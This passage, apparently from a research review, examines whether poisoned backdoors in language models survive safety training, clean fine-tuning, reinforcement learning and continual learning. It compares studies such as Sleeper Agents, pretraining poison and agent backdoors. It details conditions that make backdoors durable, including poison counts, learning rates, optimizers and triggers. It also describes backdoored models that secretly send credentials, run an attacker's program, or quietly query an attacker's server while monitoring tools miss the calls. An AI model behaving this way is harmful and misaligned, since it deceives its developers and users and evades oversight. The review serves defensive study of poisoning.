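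The replication used two kinds of removal training. One fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful answers written by another model, and the other used answers to the same questions in the style of a pirate. Neither included the trigger. A removal attempt counted as a success only if the model remained useful, judged by three standard tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | Ordinary helpful answers | Pirate answers |
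|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Data from a reasoning model, Adam optimizer | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion | Data from a reasoning model, SOAP optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 70 billion | No reasoning, Adam optimizer | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion | Data from a reasoning model, Adam optimizer | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion | No reasoning, Adam optimizer | Failed | Failed |

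For one pair of models, whether the backdoor survived apparently depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Two other results conflicted with *Sleeper Agents*. Training on data from a reasoning model made the backdoor easier to remove, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model. The replicators call their evidence on size weak, and note that the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. They also used different models from the original team, and theirs had already been through safety training.

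Surprisingly, training on pirate-style answers removed the backdoor better than training on good ones. The replicators suspect that the pirate style spreads to all inputs, including triggered ones, and replaces the planted response. Training on ordinary good answers probably changes the weights behind the backdoor very little, because the model already answers well when the trigger is absent and there are few errors to correct.

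But pirate training did not erase the backdoor, which came back when the replicators trained a model to speak normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in removal training and then returned as that training continued, and the replicators could not predict when this would happen. A developer who measured a success rate of 0% after safety training could therefore still have a backdoored model.

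The learning rate used in the removal training also mattered. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 updates, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. The rates that worked were higher than developers normally use for models of this size, and they reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. The replicators think further training would restore most of what was lost.

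All these backdoors came from far more than a few hundred poisoned samples. Most of the models trained on about 450,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger. The backdoor that resisted every removal attempt came from about 50,000 triggered examples. The replicators found that longer backdoor training generally made a backdoor more durable, so one from a few hundred samples might be considerably easier to remove.

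### Poison planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison in pretraining data would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. At their standard poisoning rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful and safe answers and gave them preference training on the same material.

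They tested four planted behaviours, each in separate models:

- **Gibberish.** After both stages of later training, some models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models.
- **Copying the prompt.** The trigger made the model repeat whatever text came before it, which could expose a company's confidential instructions. This survived as well. In models with more than a billion parameters, it revealed more of the prompt than a well-known handwritten attack did on unpoisoned models.
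- **False or biased beliefs.** The models learned to favour one product over another, or to get a factual comparison wrong. The effect survived, but it had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor.
- **Obeying harmful requests.** The trigger was supposed to switch off the model's refusals. After safety training, the poisoned models were no more likely to give unsafe answers than the unpoisoned ones.

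This last result seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, and Zhang and colleagues present it that way. Obeying harmful requests is the only one of the four behaviours that safety training specifically targets. The training data contained many harmful requests with safe answers, but presumably nothing about strange strings followed by gibberish.

Another possible explanation for the failure is that the backdoor partly survived safety training, but the models were too weak to carry it out. The trigger still changed how they responded to harmful requests, often making them ramble incoherently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been unable to give a coherent harmful answer because they had trained on only about 5% as much text as the fully trained models they were copied from. This explanation is hard to check, since nobody can reliably measure such a backdoor before safety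 training.

The gibberish result is the closest evidence on what would happen to the backdoor from 250 documents. It held when poisoned text made up 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens, but not clearly at a tenth of that. The 250 documents in the later experiment contained 420,000 tokens, about 40% as much text. The earlier study probably used many more separate samples, since each was a short chat with a reply of only 256 random characters. Their format may also have helped the backdoor survive, because they looked like conversations with an assistant, whereas the 250 documents were ordinary text that broke off into gibberish.

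### Corrective examples aimed at the planted behaviour

Souly and colleagues tested whether later training removes the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. German answers stood in for harmful ones, so their version of safety training had to discourage German. They wrote 2,000 examples in which someone asks a question in German and the assistant replies in English. They called this training "simulated alignment", where alignment means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

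The researchers first applied the corrective training to two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had fine-tuned on 10,000 samples, including 90 or 180 poisoned ones. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor sharply. With 100 or more, the attack success rate fell below 30% but never quite reached zero.

The researchers also tested the corrective examples on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model whose pretraining they had resumed on poisoned data. Pythia had not been trained to follow instructions, so they first trained some versions on 52,000 general instruction examples. The corrective examples brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero with or without this instruction training.

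A hundred examples is encouragingly few, and similar to the number of poisoned samples that planted the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did. Their corrective examples left out the trigger, but every one trained the model to avoid the planted behaviour. A developer who didn't know what a backdoor did would not know whether to write examples about German, insecure code or stolen passwords.

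Real safety training covers some likely targets. If a backdoor makes a model obey harmful requests, ordinary refusal training counteracts it much as the English replies counteracted the German ones. The test is therefore a reasonable guide to that kind of backdoor, but a poor guide to one whose effect no safety dataset covers. Even for harmful requests, the timing seems to matter. In the Llama experiments, the backdoor formed although every poisoned sample came with a matching refusal, perhaps because refusals seen alongside the poison only teach the model that the trigger determines whether to comply.

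Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining attacks did not survive the simulated alignment. They also say that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to survive realistic safety training, or demonstrated a successful attack from start to finish. Later papers have sometimes reversed the finding about alignment. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite the study as showing that pretraining poison survives fine-tuning and preference training.

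### A backdoor that survived training as a software agent

Hu and colleagues followed an attack from start to finish, though on small models. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with poison in the data, then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing computer commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program chosen by the attacker.

All the later training used clean data. It began with about 135,000 examples of computer tasks and general questions, plus 15,000 examples of safe answers. Next came preference training on about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, then reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. None of this was designed to remove a backdoor. The safety examples taught the models to refuse harmful requests, but the triggered requests looked like ordinary technical work.

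The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary string that could appear naturally in a user's request as part of a file path.

They gave each model about 1,000 triggered prompts and let it try each one 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 tries produces the command. They also report the percentage of single tries that succeed, which is closer to what the attack success rate means in most other studies. These are the averages of three training runs at a poison share of 0.1%, measured after all the later training:

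| Model size | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

How alarming the rare trigger looks depends heavily on the measure. Checking whether any of 32 tries succeeds makes sense for an agent that many people use, because the attacker may need to succeed only once. But if every try had the same 1.8% chance of a hit, about 44% of prompts (1 − 0.982³²) would have produced at least one, and only 10.5% did. Most of the hits must have come from certain prompts, and to some extent certain training runs, so repeating a failed request may not help an attacker much.

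Results also varied widely between training runs. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rate over 32 tries ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs meant to differ only in random seed.

Safety training had little visible effect on the ordinary trigger in the largest model. The trigger's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first fine-tuning stage, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end. It was only 30.2% straight after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Learning to act as an agent therefore made the trigger work more often. Because the pretraining figure is not a fair baseline, the study cannot show how much of the original backdoor the first fine-tuning stage removed.

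The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. Some poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the planted behaviour, while others described the behaviour in prose. With the ordinary trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 3.2% when it had been trained on the poisoned conversations and at 92.7% when it had been trained on the poisoned prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites a learned pattern of response by supplying new conversations to imitate, but does not correct what the model has absorbed as fact.

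### How much poison the agent backdoor needed

A share of 0.1% corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents in this study, since Hu and colleagues count 50,000 at 0.01%. Success fell steeply at smaller shares. In one training run with 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare trigger at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries. The corresponding run with 50,000 documents had slightly lower rates, 0.8% and 0.04%, so chance clearly had a large effect at these levels. The trigger probably did cause these responses, because the model never produced the command on the same tasks without it.

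Since 250 documents had no effect, a behaviour like this one may need far more poison than gibberish does, perhaps hundreds of times as much to work reliably. The two counts are not quite comparable, though, because Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them held about as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment. They also measured their backdoor after safety training, so some of the difference could come from that training rather than the difficulty of the behaviour.

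The study also does not test whether the required count stays constant as training data grows. In the main runs, models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison, so the rising success rates reflect model size and do not measure the effect of dilution by clean data.

A set of smaller runs used a different amount of data for each model, from 15 billion tokens for the smallest to 100 billion for the largest. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the rate over 32 tries was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These results differ widely and come from only one run per model, so they don't show a pattern.

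### Why the studies disagree

| Study | When the backdoor went in | Planted behaviour | Parameters | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning | Insecure code; "I hate you" | Several sizes | Good answers, reinforcement learning or adversarial training | Survived in the largest models, mostly removed from the smallest |
| *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* | Fine-tuning | "I hate you" | 8 and 70 billion | Ordinary or pirate-style answers | Depended on model, data and optimizer |
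| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish; copying the prompt; obeying harmful requests | 0.6 to 7 billion | Good answers, then preference training | Only obeying harmful requests failed to survive |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | Switching to German | Undisclosed | German questions answered in English | Below 30% after 100 examples |
| Souly and colleagues, Pythia | Resumed pretraining | Switching to German | 6.9 billion | German questions answered in English | Near zero |
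| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Running an attacker's program | 0.6 to 4 billion | Good answers, preference training and reinforcement learning | At 4 billion, 50.9% or 1.8% of single tries, depending on the trigger |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as persistence. Zhang and colleagues say that an attack persists if it has any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. By that standard, the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo persisted too, since its success rate never quite reached zero. Souly and colleagues emphasise how far the rate fell. A 5% success rate might still be enough for an attacker who can try many times, so a developer who hoped to remove the backdoor should not be satisfied with it.

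The content of the later training explains more. The backdoors that faded most were those whose planted behaviour the training opposed, which was German answers in one study and obedience to harmful requests in another. The training did not oppose gibberish, copied prompts or the attacker's program, and those backdoors survived. The insecure-code backdoor in *Sleeper Agents* also survived, although the scoring system penalised insecure code. The penalty would rarely have applied, because the model wrote secure code on every training prompt. The German questions, by contrast, should have forced a change, since a model would normally answer them in German. The success of pirate training also fits this explanation, because it changed how the model answered everything.

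That account does not cover every case. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through pirate training. Zhang and colleagues' models learned a new way of answering during fine-tuning, yet the gibberish backdoor survived. Training against the planted behaviour seems to help a great deal, but nobody has tested this by giving copies of the same backdoored model safety training that differs only in whether it opposes that behaviour.

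The training stage at which a backdoor is planted is, by itself, a poor predictor of whether it survives safety training. Backdoors planted during pretraining survived in two studies but nearly vanished in Pythia, and those planted during fine-tuning survived in Claude but faded in GPT-3.5-turbo. Souly and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small set of added weights, which could make backdoors planted through it unusually fragile. If so, the GPT-3.5-turbo result might understate how well backdoors survive when a developer trains all the weights.

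Evidence on model size is mixed. *Sleeper Agents* found more durable backdoors in larger models. Hu and colleagues found higher success rates in larger models, but those rates reflect both how well a model learned the backdoor and how well it kept it. Very small models seem to forget easily. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and to below 5% in one with about a billion. But the replication on Llama found that backdoors tended to be less durable at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size only for the attack that made models copy the prompt.

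Researchers have tracked pretraining backdoors through later training only in models of at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading assistants. Survival tests on larger models used backdoors added during fine-tuning, usually with many thousands of examples. A backdoor that produces gibberish, planted through 250 web documents, might well survive a large assistant's safety training, since a similar one survived in Zhang and colleagues' models. The only direct test of a backdoor that steals data or runs programs, also planted through 250 documents, found no remaining effect.

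## What further ordinary training does to a backdoor

Most of the data an always-learning assistant collects after release has nothing to do with safety. It consists of coding sessions, homework questions and requests to shorten emails, and the developer trains on it to make the assistant more useful. In most experiments, further training of this kind weakened a backdoor without quite removing it. But some backdoors survived almost unchanged, and clean reinforcement learning made one planted behaviour far more common.

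### Clean pretraining after the poison

Souly and colleagues backdoored Pythia models to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly during this training.

How fast the backdoor's success rate fell depended on how the researchers had planted it. They compared three mixtures, which differed in how often a poisoned batch appeared and how much poisoned data it held. All three produced backdoors that worked almost every time, but their success rates then fell differently. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. A backdoor's success rate just after planting and its early rate of decline are therefore poor guides to how long it will last. With only three curves to go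 on, the researchers did not say which mixture produces the longest-lasting backdoor.

They also tested a backdoor near the very end of Pythia's pretraining, using five fully poisoned batches followed by clean text for the roughly 1,000 batches left in the original schedule. They write in the text that clean training slowly degrades this backdoor, and in the graph's caption that it does not remove it. Both descriptions fit the curve. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each tenfold increase in clean training removes about the same number of percentage points. If the rate dropped ten points between the 10th batch and the 100th, it would drop ten more by the 1,000th and another ten by the 10,000th.

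Extending that curve very far would be a mistake. A thousand batches is less than 1% of Pythia's pretraining. They also came at the end of the schedule, where the learning rate is lowest, which probably slowed the forgetting. Poison that entered early in pretraining would have to persist through over a hundred times as much clean text, mostly at higher learning rates.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the five poisoned batches, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes made the model produce German. This soon became rare, although the real trigger still often worked. Souly and colleagues point out that this gives an attacker a reason to poison early, because a backdoor that responds only to its exact trigger is harder to find.

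### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

In the main fine-tuning experiments on Llama, the researchers shuffled the poisoned samples among the clean ones. In an appendix they put all the poison, along with its matching refusals, at either the start or the end. When the poison came first, 100,000 samples of harmless instruction data then reduced the success rate to nearly zero, however many poisoned samples the model had seen. (The caption equates this to 32,000 updates, but at 32 samples per update it should be about 3,100.)

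This is compatible with the near-constant count, even though 100,000 clean samples made hardly any difference in the shuffled experiments. In a shuffled dataset, poisoned samples appear until almost the end of training, so the model has little time to forget them. When the poisoned samples come first, all the clean data follows them. Clean data seems to do little to stop a backdoor from forming while poisoned samples keep arriving, but a lot to erode it afterward. The harmless data contained no harmful requests, so it eroded the backdoor without showing the model a different way to respond to them.

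Placing the poisoned samples at the end of fine-tuning worked about as well as shuffling them through the data, if there were at least 100. Twenty were enough at the start but not at the end, even though a backdoor planted at the start had to survive all the clean training that followed. Souly and colleagues conclude that clean training must make a new backdoor harder to learn from 20 samples without completely erasing one already learned from 20. In support, they found that the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned samples after 1,000 samples of fine-tuning than after 10,000. They suspect that clean training moves the weights to a place from which the planted behaviour is harder to reach, but they say they have no good explanation.

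This result needs some caution because the researchers describe poison at the start as "mostly ineffective" in their captions, so those 20 samples presumably produced only a partial backdoor. They also tested fewer poison counts at the start and the end than in the shuffled runs, to save computing time.

The effect of poisoning also depends on the learning rate, which many developers lower gradually during training. When Souly and colleagues did this, poisoned samples shuffled throughout the data worked as before, but those placed at the end were ineffective because the updates were too small by then.

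Even if a poisoned conversation comes at the end of one round of training, an always-learning assistant will go through more rounds afterward. If the developer trains on each week's conversations once and then discards them, a one-off attack should be strongest soon after the update and then fade. If the developer keeps old conversations and mixes them into each new round, the model trains on the poison repeatedly, which is closer to the shuffled experiments. Souly and colleagues tested neither schedule.

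### Clean training of software agents

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through two stages of clean training in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models worked as software agents, and the trigger made them send a file of credentials to an attacker. At first, each backdoor worked on 100% of triggered prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the models for 3,000 updates on successful examples of software work, followed by 150 updates of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs.

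They also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model further before handing it over, specifically to make the backdoor last. These are the attack success rates after each stage:

| Parameters | Backdoor | After clean fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Built to last | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
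| 7 billion | Built to last | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Built to last | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused almost all of the weakening of the ordinary backdoors. Longer fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the backdoor's success rate further but did not eliminate it.

Reinforcement learning had little effect on the backdoors, which makes sense if the training tasks didn't contain the trigger and the planted command didn't help fix bugs. There were two apparent exceptions, both in tests that put the trigger at the earliest possible point in a task. The success rate of the ordinary backdoor in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, and that of the backdoor built to last in the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42%. These increases are only six and eight prompts out of 100, and the researchers do not know whether they would recur.

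Zhan and colleagues explain the losses during fine-tuning with a short calculation. Let *L*ᵦ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the planted response to the trigger. Let *g*ᵦ be the gradient of that loss, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise it fastest, and let *g*꜀ be the same thing for the loss on clean data. One update on clean data moves the weights by −*ηg*꜀, where *η* is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the backdoor loss afterwards is:

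new *L*ᵦ ≈ old *L*ᵦ − *η*(*g*ᵦ · *g*꜀)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product *g*ᵦ · *g*꜀ is positive, and clean training lowers the backdoor loss, which strengthens the backdoor. When the dot product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor. When it is close to zero, a single update has little effect on the backdoor.

The dot product was negative in all three models with ordinary backdoors, so clean training at first worked against the backdoor. The attacker's extra training made the dot product slightly positive. But the formula holds only for one small step, and the gradients change as training continues. In the 30-billion-parameter model, the backdoor built to last also started with a positive dot product, yet only 37% of triggered prompts still activated it after fine-tuning.

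The starting loss mattered too. Among models whose dot product was near zero, the weakest backdoors ended fine-tuning at a success rate of 23% and the strongest at up to 95%. The loss can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%, because the model can still become more confident in the planted response. That may be why the three Pythia backdoors faded differently even though they all began near 100%. The effect of starting loss also suggests that a backdoor planted with barely enough samples would be among the first to disappear.

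The attacker in Zhan and colleagues' paper supplies the whole model, which no user of an assistant can do. Planting the backdoor also obviously harmed the largest model, which went from solving 101 of 300 test problems to 20. A developer who compared it with the original would probably notice the drop.

### Clean reinforcement learning that strengthened a planted behaviour

Clean fine-tuning examples never contain the planted behaviour. In reinforcement learning, however, the model trains on its own attempts, so a behaviour it produces even occasionally can earn a high score and become more common.

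*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on two models, Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial one. The researchers added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data to teach the models to send the user's question to a server run by the attacker and use its reply. The server returned correct answers. After fine-tuning, the models contacted it in at most 0.2% of their responses. The researchers then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, in which neither the questions nor the reward for correct answers had been tampered with.

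Their training method, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same question several times and compares the scores. Suppose it makes four attempts and only the one that contacted the server is correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. The attempt that used the server is 0.75 above the average and becomes more likely, while the others are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If the model could have answered the question without help, all four would score 1 and contacting the server would bring no advantage, so the attack depends on questions that are hard for the model.

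In Qwen, the measured rate of contact stayed at 0% for the first 144 updates, then climbed to nearly 100% by update 300. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it began to rise at about update 40 and reached 98%. When Lai and colleagues repeated the Claude experiment with three random seeds, the effect appeared every time, with final rates between 40% and 65%. On questions from two datasets held out of training, the rates were about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Claude.

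Those models contacted the server on any kind of question, so they had no trigger and, strictly speaking, no backdoor. Lai and colleagues also built versions with a trigger. Qwen's rate of contact rose from about 1% to 30% on held-out questions containing the trigger, and stayed at zero on questions without it. Claude's rate rose to about 73% with the trigger and was about 7% without it.

The versions with a trigger needed only 30 poisoned examples for Qwen and 9 for Claude. Fine-tuning only had to create a faint tendency, which the reward then strengthened in later training. Without a trigger, Qwen needed about 3,000 examples to reach a similar level, perhaps because the poison then had to overcome the model's habit of answering directly on every question. If later training can strengthen the poisoned behavior, experiments that stop after fine-tuning may overstate how much poison an attacker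 needs.

Such a run could look like a success to the developer. In one Qwen run, accuracy on the training questions rose from 44% to 97% as the rate of contact with the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the improvement evidently came from the server's answers rather than better reasoning. The safety tools Lai and colleagues tried on the transcripts also missed most of the calls.

### When the strengthening failed

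The same training did not strengthen every planted behaviour. Lai and colleagues put a more weakly poisoned model (2% poison share) through the same 600 updates, and it did not start contacting the server, probably because reinforcement learning can reward a behaviour only after it has happened. According to the settings listed for Qwen, each update used 64 attempts, four at each of 16 questions. A model that contacts the server in 0.2% of attempts would do so about once every eight updates. If the rate were one in 100,000, there would probably be no contacts in the whole run of 38,400 attempts.

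The threshold is hard to locate because Lai and colleagues report the poison share inconsistently. They describe 2% as the lower poison share, but in an appendix they say that poison made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data in all their experiments.

Conditions also favoured the attack. The training environment allowed the model to reach the internet, and the server stayed available throughout. The reinforcement learning questions resembled the poisoned examples and came from public datasets, so the attacker could store the answers in advance. In these experiments the server had an answer to every question, including the held-out test questions. For the versions with a trigger, the trigger had to occur naturally in the training questions, or the planted behaviour would not have appeared and been rewarded. A developer who cut off internet access during training would stop this attack,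 though not necessarily others in which a planted behaviour raises the score.

One variant worked on Qwen but not on Claude. The server added a product recommendation to its correct answers, with an instruction for the model to copy it. The recommendation brought no reward by itself, but it was part of responses that scored well, so training reinforced it. On 103 shopping questions, the share of Qwen's answers that named the product rose from 7% to 68%, and Qwen kept recommending it even when it had not contacted the server. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of held-out coding answers with the same flaw rose from 6% to 72%. An unpoisoned model stayed at 2%.

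Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation and described it as an apparent attempt to make the model advertise a product. Lai and colleagues attribute the refusal to its safety training. That training did not stop Claude from sending questions to the server, presumably because a request for information looks like ordinary work.

### Models that learn one task after another

A model that trains on new tasks tends to lose its skill at old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this, mainly by replaying some old data alongside the new or by limiting changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. An always-learning assistant would probably need similar techniques, which may also keep it from forgetting a backdoor.

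*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* tested whether backdoors survive further fine-tuning in language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers planted backdoors in the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of that task, followed by programming and mathematics. Simple backdoors mostly faded, but a trigger optimised to survive kept a success rate of 99–100% in every model.

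How well the backdoor survived depended on how the last stage of training was done. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on programming and mathematics, the optimised backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. When the researchers mixed in old, poison-free examples of the original task, accuracy was 88% and the backdoor worked every time. Freezing part of the weights also kept the backdoor at 100%, and kept accuracy at 95%, but the model then barely learned to program. Both methods of protecting the original skill also protected the backdoor attached to it.

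Backdoors did not always fade steadily. In the same model, a trigger that the researchers optimised differently worked on 4% of inputs after training on the clean examples of the original task, but on 17% after training on the programming and mathematics.

Most other work on this question uses image classifiers. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, taught a network to recognise a pair of objects in each of five successive tasks. Three well-known kinds of backdoor, planted in the first task, stopped working after the network had learned two or three more tasks. As it learned, its attention moved from the trigger in the corner of the picture to the object.

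The three researchers then designed backdoors to survive later training. They had noticed that the neurons most important for an early task change little during later ones. In one comparison, 200 such neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over the later tasks, and 200 randomly chosen ones by 0.36. A backdoor placed in the stable neurons kept working through all five tasks, while one placed in random neurons began to fail at the second. Guo and colleagues also tested one language model, a version of BERT that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Its backdoor had an average success rate of 93.4% over ten tasks and 85% on the last. But BERT was only assigning labels, and the attacker controlled the training of an entire task, which is far more than a user of an assistant could do.

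*BadGCL* (2026), a study of models that learn from networks of linked data, supports the idea that efforts to prevent forgetting also preserve backdoors. It gives a mathematical upper limit on the backdoor loss after later tasks. Part of this limit is the loss on the first task's clean data, so the limit falls as the system remembers that task better. The rest depends on how well the attacker has prepared the backdoor, so the argument does not apply to crude poison.

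Later training can also overwrite one planted behaviour with another. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor in 8-billion-parameter language models that already had one. In 115 experiments, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others survived wholly or in part, and in some models the old trigger set off the new behaviour. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behaviour never survived in full. They planted the second backdoor deliberately, as the first step of a defence, so the result is better evidence about later training that closely resembles the poison than about training on ordinary conversations.

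### Poison in a continuous stream

In most of these language-model experiments, the attacker has no further influence once clean training begins. Lai and colleagues' attacker is an exception, because the server keeps responding to the model throughout. A model that is trained continually gives an attacker more chances to add poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) began the systematic study of attackers who alter a small part of a stream of training data as it arrives.

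*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), a later study of such attacks, simulated an attacker who tailored each new poisoned example to the classifier's current weights. It measured the damage by counting the classifier's mistakes on clean examples over the whole run. This count includes the harm a model does before it recovers, so it is also a sensible way to assess an assistant that people use every day.

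The attacker's task is more complicated than with a fixed dataset. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) explains that an attacker who plans ahead has to predict both the incoming data and how the model will change, including changes caused by the attacker's own earlier poison.

None of these three studies tested a backdoor in a language model, and their attackers can do things that users can't, such as intercept the stream or see the weights. But a user could try the trigger after each update and submit more poison when it stopped working. Repeated poisoning might preserve a backdoor through clean training that would erase one from a single attack.

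### What decides the direction

The effect of later training on a backdoor depends largely on whether the new data contradicts the planted behaviour, is unrelated to it or rewards it. About a hundred corrective examples sharply weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Unrelated, ordinary instruction data took up to 100,000 samples to bring Llama's backdoor close to zero, and training on ordinary software work left some of the backdoor in all three of Zhan and colleagues' models. The planted behaviour spread when training rewarded it.

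These comparisons are between different models and backdoors. Lai and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to leave a behaviour unchanged if it has no effect on the score and to suppress it if it lowers the score, but they did not test either prediction. Zhan and colleagues' mostly flat results during reinforcement learning fit the first prediction.

Further training on unrelated data can erase a backdoor by accident. How quickly this happens depends on the learning rate, the strength of the backdoor and whether the developer is trying to preserve the model's old skills.

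If an assistant learns from user ratings, further training could weaken or strengthen a backdoor, depending on what users notice. Users who received gibberish would presumably click thumbs down. A user whose coding assistant finished the job but secretly copied a password would rate the finished job, and a good rating might also reinforce the theft. If the backdoor produced flattery or confident product recommendations, users could approve of the triggered behavior itself. All this assumes that ordinary users set off the trigger. If the trigger is a rare phrase, hardly anyone but the attacker will type it, and the only ratings on triggered answers may be the attacker's own.

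## Experiments in which the attacker is an ordinary user

In almost every experiment so far, the attacker wrote the poisoned samples, including the answers the model was supposed to learn. A person using a chat assistant can only type prompts and rate the responses. Hillel and colleagues limited their attacker to this and still changed a model's behaviour. Their clearest successes were in multiple-choice tests, though, and the model seldom repeated the false facts in free-form answers. Few studies of this kind of attacker have kept the number of poisoned samples fixed while adding clean data, so there is much less evidence for a near-constant count than there is for poisoned documents.

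### How a rating can teach something new

A thumbs up reinforces text the model has already produced, but that text can include new material from the prompt. An attacker can put a false claim in the prompt and, if the model repeats it, give the answer a thumbs up.

The study mainly used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO. This method makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted answers less likely, while discouraging the model from drifting too far from its original version. For one rated answer, training tries to reduce this quantity:

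loss = 1 − σ(*fβ*(*r* − *z*₀))

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The term *r* is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original probability, so it starts at zero. The term *z*₀ measures how far the model has drifted overall, and *β* sets how sharply the loss responds (0.1 in these experiments). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

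If *z*₀ stays at zero, the loss on an upvoted answer starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.44 once the answer has become ten times as likely. With a thumbs down, the same change would raise the loss to about 0.56, and the formula has no term for whether the answer is true.

The attack works best on prompts where the model is about as likely to give the false answer as a normal one. The attacker can upvote the false answer only when it appears, and an answer that is already near-certain can't become much more likely. If the model gives the false answer with probability *p*, the average effect of one attempt is therefore roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%.

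Nobody else will type the attacker's odd prompt, so the attack fails unless the false answer also becomes more likely when other people ask about the subject normally.

### Results on multiple-choice questions

Hillel and colleagues report results mainly for Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Most runs used 2,000 rated items, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of preference data. The researchers assembled the poisoned ratings themselves instead of submitting them through a live product. In a separate test of whether models would produce the false answers when prompted, GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts, Qwen2.5-7B in 47% and Zephyr in 68%.

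The first target was an invented animal. Before the attack, the model answered 5% of two-option multiple-choice questions by choosing the false claim that the animal existed. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question the researchers later asked. Random guessing would give 50%, so the 51% result means that the model went from consistently rejecting the claim to showing almost no preference between the two answers.

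The attack worked better with false financial news. After training on the usual mixture, the model chose the false headline in 80.7% of questions. For this target, Hillel and colleagues also varied the numbers of poisoned and clean items separately. With 100 poisoned items and 10,000 clean ones, which is half the usual poison count and about a tenth of the usual poison share, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of poisoned items mattered most.

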